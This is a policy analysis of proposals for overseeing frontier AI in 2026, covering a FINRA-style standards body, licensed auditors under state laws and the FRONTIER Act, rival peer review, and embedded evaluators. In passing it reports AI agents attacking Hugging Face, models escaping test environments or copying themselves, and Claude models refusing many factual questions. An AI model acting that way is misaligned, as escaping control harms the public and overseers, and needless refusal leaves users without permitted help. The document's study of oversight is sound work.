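In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy say that a FINRA-style body reporting to the SEC could work. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST. All three think that using FINRA as a model matters less than how the designers handle five problems.

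The first concern is independence. The paper compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's board has a majority of public members, which helps, but the paper reports concerns about "composition drift", where the board's attention can move away from what the public needs as public members' own conflicts of interest change, even if the number of independent seats stays the same.

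They find FINRA least useful as a guide on national security, because no examination of a brokerage has ever produced information that itself had national security value. A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. It could turn into an intelligence service without an intelligence service's protections if it became too close to the security agencies, but if it kept too far from them, dangerous abilities might go unexamined until an adversary discovered them.

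The authors also doubt that allied governments would accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. They add that the American public might distrust an organisation that tested for bioweapons and cyberattacks but ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Hassabis's narrow remit is easier to defend on this second point than they suggest. A body that had to assess every model's effect on employment would have a much harder job and might do the urgent work worse.

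The fourth problem is access and talent. Companies now give outsiders access under confidentiality agreements, one release at a time, and most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. A standards body might attract some of them with higher pay, but it would have to bar them from judging a former employer or a company they hoped to join. The last problem is measurement. Tests go out of date, their results often carry unreported uncertainty, and a certificate may mean little after the developer changes the system.

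Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy respond by separating three functions and their funding from the start:

1. *Safety specifications*, which define what counts as "safe" and "tested". Only neutral money from outside the industry should pay for these.
2. *Infrastructure*, the shared equipment and software for testing. AI companies could pay for this through an engineering body such as MLCommons, a consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware.
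3. *Evaluation*, the testing of particular models.

This is a clear improvement on Hassabis's plan, in which one organisation, funded mostly by the industry, would decide what counts as a frontier model, write the tests and help run them. It also looks affordable, because writing specifications takes experts and time but relatively little computing power. The companies could still supply the computing power, which is the expensive part.

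But complete separation would be hard to maintain. A specification might require a test for deception, while the shared software determined which kinds of deception a tester could detect. If companies controlled that software, they would have some influence over the results without changing the standard. Neutral funding is also scarce, because some of the biggest private donors to AI safety research have had investments in AI companies. Public funding would avoid that conflict, but Congress would have to renew it and could cut it after an unpopular decision.

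### A fixed route to compulsory review

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary system. But he wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one, according to Kahn, and independent audits of whether companies have met the body's standards.

Hassabis's version has no such roadmap. He wrote that the change could follow "quickly" once the assessments are effective and robust, but he didn't set a date or say how robustness would be judged or who would decide. Developers could always find fault with the tests, often correctly, because the science of testing AI is young. A company that benefited from delay could therefore keep asking for better tests without ever opposing compulsory review in principle.

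A new law could make review compulsory on a fixed date unless an independent panel found that the tests did not work. Opponents would then have to persuade the panel to stop the change, whereas under Hassabis's plan supporters have to get Congress to act after the voluntary scheme is running. A fixed date could make flawed tests compulsory, which might block harmless models and let dangerous ones through. The law could address this by starting with the tests that experts trust most and adding others as they improve.

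Some critics would object even then. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that self-regulation "is not viable" because conflicts of interest are bound to follow. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called the plan a "self-serving roadmap". Their objection is strongest for the voluntary stage, when a company could leave if it disliked a result, and weaker if review is compulsory and a supervisor can overrule the body. Hassabis has so far not guaranteed that the plan would reach that later stage.

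### Praise in July and an accord in September

The plan drew unusually broad praise. Altman called it "thoughtful". Musk, who rarely agrees with Altman, called it "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions". Nadella, his colleague Mustafa Suleyman, and Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, endorsed it too. These endorsements did not commit their companies to submit a model or pay a fee. Musk was also promoting his own plan for peer review that month.

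David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. He had lobbied against even the voluntary review in Trump's June order, so his support may mean he expected the new body to do little to restrain anyone. Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials before he published. He told Axios that the administration's response sounded "very positive" and that he hoped to see the body operating "before year-end".

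Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was already considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Trump had not yet seen it, according to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. Their sources said the plan would give the AI industry and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards.

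Giving banks a say could improve on Hassabis's board. They would suffer from an AI cyberattack, so they have reason to want strict tests, and they have enough money and expertise to argue with developers. They would be less useful on biological weapons, where they have no particular knowledge or interest.

In the accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, each company agreed to monitor its own models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document creates no common auditor or testing method. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which is about as close as the accord comes to Hassabis's plan. Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan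 Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump said then that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain how it would work.

The idea of a self-regulatory organisation came up again in October, when Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a former chairman of the SEC, so he has supervised FINRA. Under the White House plan, he "may permit" industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Companies don't need permission to write voluntary standards together, but they would need the government's help to make them binding. Clayton has argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harm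 from AI. The force's charter also warns against overregulation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

Stan (2026) reported in mid-October, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, that the force had told AI companies to report incidents and had 120 days to review the risks and existing laws. On 3 December its members met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed deadlines with them. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026. They aim to have their board committees meet to review compliance by 31 January 2027, and promised minimum standards for internal controls by the same date.

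CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* does not mention a shared standards body. With less than a month of 2026 left, there was no public sign of the organisation that Hassabis had hoped would be operating by then. The force could still recommend a standards body when it reports early in 2027.

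## Could licensed private auditors do it?

Hassabis's plan would make one standards body responsible for testing every frontier model. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a 2019 paper by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, proposed a less centralised arrangement. Private firms would compete to check AI developers, and the government would license and supervise those firms. Clark was OpenAI's policy director at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Hadfield, who studies law and AI and is now at Johns Hopkins University, was advising OpenAI.

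Illinois and California both passed laws on private AI audits in 2026. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, comes closer to what Clark and Hadfield proposed.

### How a regulatory market would work

Clark and Hadfield thought officials would be too slow and know too little about the technology to write detailed rules for AI. In their scheme, the government sets only the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators devise their own rules and tests for achieving it, then apply for a licence. Each developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. If a regulator's clients miss the target, the government can revoke its licence.

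The most lenient regulator would probably win the most customers if its license couldn't be revoked. The threat of revocation makes leniency risky, so regulators should instead compete by finding cheaper or better ways to reach the same target.

Judging private regulators by their clients' failures works best when failures are common enough to count, as car accidents are. Suppose the government capped each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe at 0.1% a year. If a careless regulator let one client's risk rise to 1%, there would still be about a 90% chance of that client causing no catastrophe in ten years. The government would have no failures to judge the regulator by until a catastrophe happened. It could count near misses instead, such as a model escaping from its test environment. The 80-odd losses of control that OpenAI reported to California suggest there would be plenty to count.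 But developers would need to report these events directly to the government, because a private regulator would not want to draw attention to its clients' failures.

The outcome in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a balance of costs and benefits. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk far enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh what remains, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Read literally, the test is:

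sum of (probability × size) for the benefits > sum of (probability × size) for the catastrophes

A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a million deaths in a year has an expected toll of 100 deaths. If its medical research seemed likely to save 200 lives in the same year, the model would pass the test. Many people would reject that trade. Developers can also easily predict large benefits, and experts on pathogens and hacking would have to estimate the value of medical research. A simple upper limit on risk would be easier to apply, although nobody can measure the risk very well yet.

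### One audit, from licence to published report

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not apply to Heron, our imaginary model, which took 3.6 × 10^25. If Heron's maker used four times as much computation to train a successor, Heron 2, the new model would take 1.44 × 10^26 operations and be covered.

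The maker's size also matters. A developer is "very large" if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Heron's maker earns $2 billion a year, or $6 billion over three years, so it qualifies if it has also spent enough. It would then need an assessment by a licensed *independent verification organisation* ("verifier").

To get a licence, a verifier would send a plan to a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. The plan would describe the verifier's tests, how it would keep them up to date, how it would have developers correct problems, and its staff's qualifications. The under secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the verifier was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

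Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, expects the bill to create a competitive market in which Heron's maker would choose a verifier and agree a fee. The verifier would review the company's safety framework, its management, how it monitors risks and how it has responded to those it found. If the verifier discovered an easy way around Heron 2's filters, it would recommend a fix and check whether the company had made it.

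The verifier's report would go to the Commerce Department through a secure channel, and state attorneys general could sign up to receive reports too. Published documents could leave out some sensitive information, with reasons given. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

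If Heron 2 later turned out to be badly protected, the verifier would lose its licence unless it had warned of the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the company ignored. This gives the verifier a strong reason to be honest, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness, as doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary tests. The Commerce Department would have to punish useless warnings as well as missed ones, or important findings could get lost among the useless ones.

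The bill also requires an annual audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. This requirement covers smaller developers too, starting at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and the auditor doesn't need a licence. The audit is easier to carry out than a verifier's assessment, but it shows much less. If Heron's maker had promised to test its filters once a year, the auditor would check that it had done so, but only the verifier would assess whether once a year was enough.

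### What the laws and the bill require

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, after the House passed it 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. Large developers will have to hire an independent third party every year to check that they comply with the law, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits start on 1 January 2028, more than a year after most of the break-ins of 2026. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) adds that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

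California, by contrast, regulated auditors before it required any frontier developer to hire one. Its law on verifiers, SB 813, began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, turned it into an AI bill under which private bodies would have checked and certified models. If a certified model injured someone, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence against the lawsuit.

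Lawmakers then weakened that protection to a *rebuttable presumption*, meaning a court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption and would have set up a state commission to appoint verifiers. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of that version. The final version replaced the commission with an existing body, the Government Operations Agency.

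The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September does not require anyone to hire a verifier, and an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Removing the legal protection was sensible, because if a certificate could defeat a victim's claim, developers would have had a reason to buy one from the most lenient verifier. But it also removed their main reason to volunteer. A company might even avoid an audit for fear that a critical report would come up in court.

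The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell an audit of compliance with California's AI rules without registering. Auditors may not check their own work or have an interest in the company that would compromise their judgement, though the company can pay them a reasonable fee. Nobody who was responsible for a system in the previous 12 months may audit it. The successive texts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an earlier version also banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans this only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterwards has an obvious reason to be lenient.

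AB 1405 also sends the auditor's report to the company, with no general duty to publish it or give it to the state. The report must list any gaps in the auditor's access and evidence, which is useful because it lets at least the company's board tell a partial inspection from a complete one.

| | Duty on developers | Auditors' access | Licensing | Liability | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | None | No right of access | State agency designates verifiers and can end the designation | Courts can consider an audit but need not accept it | Criteria due by January 2028; Newsom has ordered them by May 2027 |
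| California AB 1405 | None | No right of access; reports must list gaps | Compulsory registration of auditors | No protection | Registration compulsory from January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual compliance audit | The act sets requirements | No licensing scheme in the official summary | Fines, but no private lawsuits under the act | January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Annual compliance audit; verifier's assessment for very large developers | Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for assessments | Revocable federal licence for verifiers | An early draft shielded verifiers from liability | First audits a year after the bill becomes law |

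The early draft's protection for verifiers, described in IAPP's *A view from DC*, would have undermined the bill's incentives. A verifier that missed an obvious danger could still have lost its licence, but the people harmed might have been unable to sue it. Without some protection, though, a small verifier could face a billion-dollar lawsuit over one mistake, and few organisations would take the job. Congress could cap a verifier's liability or require it to carry insurance, while leaving it fully liable for dishonesty.

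Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising bill so far on frontier AI. He likes that it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law, where they would soon go out of date. As introduced, the bill would override state laws on AI audits, including the one in Illinois. Trahan's planned rewrite would override only weaker state laws, so it might leave the Illinois law in place.

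### What California's panel recommended

Newsom had decided by mid-September that California's new laws would work too slowly. Besides bringing forward the criteria for verifiers, he told the agency to finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. He also asked for advice on stronger measures. The report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it with the state's emergency office and a panel of four outside experts, none of whom works for an AI developer.

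Hadfield was one of the four. The others were Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who has advised the US AI Safety Institute; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. Because Hadfield took part, the report's support for licensed verifiers isn't wholly independent evidence for her idea. But the report departs from a pure regulatory market. It recommends that the state set safety standards that every company must meet, and that verifiers check developers throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Checks during training would cover the stage when the research model that attacked Hugging Face was still inside OpenAI.

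Besides 48-hour incident reporting and an emergency shutdown power, the report makes three recommendations that would repair most of the weaknesses in SB 813:

- *Licences.* The state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or lacked technical skill.
- *Assignment.* The state should consider assigning verifiers to companies, so that companies could not choose their own.
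- *Access and reporting.* Verifiers would have enough access to models to do their work, and would give regulators their findings without redactions.

Officials could use the shutdown power when they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the order would take effect before a judge reviewed it, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, the government would have to persuade a judge before halting a model. California's sequence suits an emergency better, because a model that is copying itself onto other computers could spread further before a hearing. But a wrongly accused company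 would lose business until a court ruled.

CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that Newsom has returned to an idea from SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024. The summer's attacks gave him good reason to change his mind, and he is widely expected to run for president. The recommendations will not be binding until the legislature acts.

One of the report's smaller recommendations is to pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. The surcharge would be a modest tax on large developers if audits were compulsory, but it would discourage companies from being audited if audits stayed voluntary.

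Companies have reacted cautiously. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, was encouraged that the report moved the debate on independent evaluation forward, but he did not endorse the shutdown power. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had already accepted outside checks in their federal proposals. Others in the industry have objected more openly to the federal version. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an early draft of the FRONTIER Act, which would have required audits twice a year. The July bill has annual compliance audits instead. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors, but each can pick its own.

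### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

All three laws and the bill allow or require a developer to hire its own auditor, and they try to limit the resulting conflict of interest. SB 813, for example, forbids fees that depend on the result. That stops outright bribery, but a verifier would still know that it might lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

Credit ratings show how this can distort judgement. Investors used to pay for corporate bond ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie later compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. Standard & Poor's ratings rose to match them once it charged issuers too.

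The consequences were much worse with mortgage securities, because a few banks brought the agencies a great deal of business. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It eventually downgraded 83% of them, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. An agency paid by investors could have made that mistake too, so the 2008 collapse doesn't show how much of the damage came from the fees.

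A field experiment in India gives much cleaner evidence. In the state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change this system for a treatment group of 233 factories, chosen at random from 473 around Ahmedabad and Surat. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their auditors as before.

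In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They sent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust from chimneys, but the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. In the treatment group, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and were more truthful in the treatment group, so the improvement can't just be due to better auditors. Factories in the treatment group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with how much factories varied, and most of the reduction came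 from the worst polluters.

This is good evidence for letting the state assign AI auditors and pay them from a common fund. The California panel's suggestion goes in that direction, and Anthropic has proposed both measures for federal law. But the experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show that any one of them would be enough. An AI scheme with the common fund but not the repeat measurements might achieve much less. CAISI could repeat a sample of each auditor's tests on the same version of a model, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' measurements.

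Other parts of the experiment carry over less well. Random assignment makes an auditor less dependent on any one client, but with about five frontier developers, an auditor would probably meet the same company again within a few years. The Gujarat auditors' main problem was also honesty, since they could find the truth by measuring the smoke from a chimney. An AI auditor with no reason to lie could still miss a dangerous ability because nobody knew how to test for it. Better incentives would help with that only slowly, by encouraging auditors to invest in better tests.

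Even auditors who take no fees from AI companies can face pressure from them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, so that the companies keep working with them. METR is a non-profit funded by donations, and its policy has been not to take payment from developers for evaluations, but it still needs access to their models. A legal right to examine the models would remove most of this pressure, which a common fund would not address.

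### How many auditors are there?

Probably no more than a dozen or two private organisations have tested unreleased frontier models for catastrophic risks, though no official count exists and California's register may not open until 2029. Most specialise. SecureBio works on biological weapons, Irregular on hacking and Apollo Research on deception. Hardly any could assess a developer's models, security and management together, as the FRONTIER Act would require. Anthropic concedes in its framework that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

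Large accounting firms could fill some of the gap. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its rules if they follow their profession's standards, which makes it easy for these firms to enter the market. They are good at checking whether a company did what it promised, so they could do compliance audits like those in Illinois. They would need to hire biologists and hackers before they could judge whether a model was dangerous.

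Auditors' access today depends on what each company offers. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 for about four weeks before its release in 2025 and received some information about the model's training. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. OpenAI also set the limits of METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Council on Foreign Relations experts warn that independence is of little use if an auditor can evaluate only what it is allowed to see.

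Giving auditors more access also creates a danger, because they may handle models with their safeguards switched off. SB 813 requires California to consider a verifier's cybersecurity failures when deciding whether to suspend it. If the state applied that rule strictly, it might exclude Irregular over the faulty test set-ups of 2026, even though Irregular is one of the few organisations with enough experience to do the work. The state will have to choose between excluding such verifiers and supervising their tests closely until there are more verifiers.

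## Can companies police themselves and one another?

California won't make AI auditors register until 2029. Elon Musk considers even six months a long wait because developers release new models so quickly. In July 2026, he proposed that rival companies start checking one another's models immediately. Two other arrangements from 2026 also need no new regulator. Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company, and six companies have signed an accord with President Trump under which they monitor themselves and hire their own auditors.

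| | Who looks | What they see | How they can object | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's peer review | Rival developers | A finished model, a week or two before release | Warn the developer | The government acts if the developer ignores the warning |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Six staff of METR, a non-profit | Most internal systems and documents | Publish their findings, with limited redactions | Nothing automatic |
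| White House Accord | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | Whatever the company agrees to show them | Report to a committee of the board | The committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |

### Review by rivals

Musk's plan would draw on the people who know most about frontier models. It would ease the shortage of auditors because rivals already have experienced testers and plenty of computing power. Developers would also discuss safety and security every few weeks. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Musk told *The Economist* he and Sam Altman, who have been fighting in court, could put aside their differences for the plan.

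In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. But the models were already on sale when they were tested. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, though it still allowed access for safety tests.

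Access to an unreleased model would reveal much more. A competitor could change its own plans in response to what it saw, or train on the model's answers. The developer could reduce this risk by limiting the number of prompts and giving access only to the rival's safety staff, but a reviewer with few prompts would find fewer faults. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that xAI has not joined, avoid the problem by not sharing unreleased models. They share information about vulnerabilities and threats instead, since a company loses little by warning others about a new method of attack.

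Rivals also have mixed motives for objecting. Suppose the maker of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, plans to launch it a week before a competitor's model. The competitor would gain from a delay, so it might exaggerate a fault. But Heron's maker will soon review the competitor's model and could retaliate. There are only about five frontier developers, so they might all learn to go easy on one another. The government would then have trouble telling a real warning from a tactical one, and could not take silence as a sign of safety.

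One remedy would be to require reviewers to give CAISI, the government's testing body, evidence it could reproduce, such as the prompts that got around Heron's filters. Officials could then confirm the fault without trusting the competitor. To discourage leniency, the companies could publish each review after the launch, which would embarrass a reviewer who had missed an obvious danger.

Antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to act together on what they find. A company can delay its own model after hearing a warning, but an agreement among competitors to delay could be illegal even if they meant well. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. Sharing warnings is legally safer. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that companies could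 generally exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law.

Dario Amodei has asked for officials to attend when companies discuss the pace of releases, to make sure they are not colluding, according to The Tribune. That would help, but it wouldn't fully protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies accused of fixing prices could not defend themselves by saying that federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it. Private plaintiffs can also sue even if the government doesn't object, and some have already done so over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A joint slowdown would probably need an exemption from Congress.

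Musk also assumes that the government could act on a warning the developer had ignored, but no American law clearly lets the government stop a release. Officials could use export controls, as they did against Anthropic in June, or ask the company to wait, as they asked OpenAI. A dependable last resort would require something like the blocking power that Anthropic wants Congress to create.

A review just before release would also miss dangers that appear earlier. For example, no rival would have seen the research model that helped attack Hugging Face. Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow down but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

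### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, deals with the earlier stages. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) reads this as an admission that a long report isn't necessarily complete. Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders permanent access similar to what its employees have. These *embedded evaluators* would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models.

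This was the first step of a three-step plan. Under the other two, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Altman called it "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

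Amodei had written that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October both companies were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might leak trade secrets or take them to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

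Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its negotiations, and that it wanted to approve reports only from evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve whole reports and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. Neither reply rules out the account of 5 October, because Anthropic's position had reportedly changed by 8 October.

A week later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced its terms with METR, one of the two research groups that had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes them:

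- *Access.* Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic, and can see roughly what its own risk assessors see. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models.
- *Publication.* Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with them, without revealing what they hide.
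- *Other evaluators.* Anthropic is developing three levels of access, with METR on the highest. Evaluators on the lowest level do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's August risk report, is at this level.

The right to complain about redactions is probably the most useful of these terms. Without it, readers could mistake a heavily cut report for a complete one. METR had also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which matter because employees may be reluctant to criticise their employer in front of a manager.

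Anthropic says evaluators should have no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR nearly meets this test, but it depends on the companies for access. Faculty, the AI business that Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, is a more doubtful choice. Its owner, the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Faculty would be judging the work of its parent company's business partner, and perhaps safeguards that its parent had helped to build.

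By the time of METR's arrival at Anthropic, OpenAI had not presented a plan for its own embedded evaluators, a month after Altman's promise.

### How close is the comparison with bank supervisors?

Anderson Cooper of CNN asked Amodei what power the evaluators would have. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, who work inside banks and check their practices day to day, but he didn't say what powers the evaluators would have. The law lets bank supervisors demand a bank's records, and their agencies can order a bank to stop a practice or remove its executives. Supervisors normally keep their findings confidential, partly to avoid starting a run on the bank. METR, by contrast, can publish its findings but cannot make Anthropic change anything. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, though doing so after a critical report would look terrible.

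Even with that authority, bank supervisors have missed dangers or failed to act on those they saw. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's main regulator had about 65 examiners stationed at the bank, but they didn't recognise the danger in trades that cost the bank more than $6 billion. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had been too slow to force the bank to fix its problems. METR could at least have told the public about a warning that a company ignored.

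Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says the team should grow as models become more capable. Six is not obviously too few by headcount alone. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in 2012, or roughly 4,000 for each bank examiner, and Anthropic is far smaller. But bank examiners follow procedures that regulators have refined for decades, while METR's staff have to devise their own tests as well as read what employees send them, so Krell is right to call this a pilot.

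Embedding evaluators in AI companies would make it harder for the companies to limit inquiries after an incident. OpenAI confined METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face to a single week. It could not have done so as easily if METR's team had been inside OpenAI in the weeks before the attack and already knew what had happened in them. The team might also have seen the warnings that OpenAI missed, but this is a weaker argument for embedding evaluators, because the team might have missed them too among so many logs.

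### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with six executives: Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control: internal monitoring, a team to check that monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The monitoring runs during training and after release, and covers dangers such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. Each company also promises to make sure its models do not break into other systems.

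The accord's best feature is that monitoring starts during training instead of just before release. Anthropic's proposed framework and OpenAI's blueprint focus more on models close to release. The accord also lets auditors complain to someone other than the managers whose work they have criticised.

But the committee's independence depends on the board, and Zuckerberg and Musk control enough votes to replace directors they dislike. Since 2024, OpenAI has had a safety committee with the power to delay a release, and the company's agents still attacked Hugging Face. A committee can act only on what staff report to it, and OpenAI's staff had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

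The accord does not require the auditor to publish anything and sets no penalty for companies that break their promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Axios summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord says that codifying the four steps in law "may make sense" as the technology develops, though Crowell & Moring's lawyers point out that it doesn't support doing so now.

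The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. The FTC could treat a false claim to have an independent auditor as deception. If Anthropic and OpenAI go public, investors could also sue over false claims. A promise as vague as "robust internal controls" would be harder to enforce this way.

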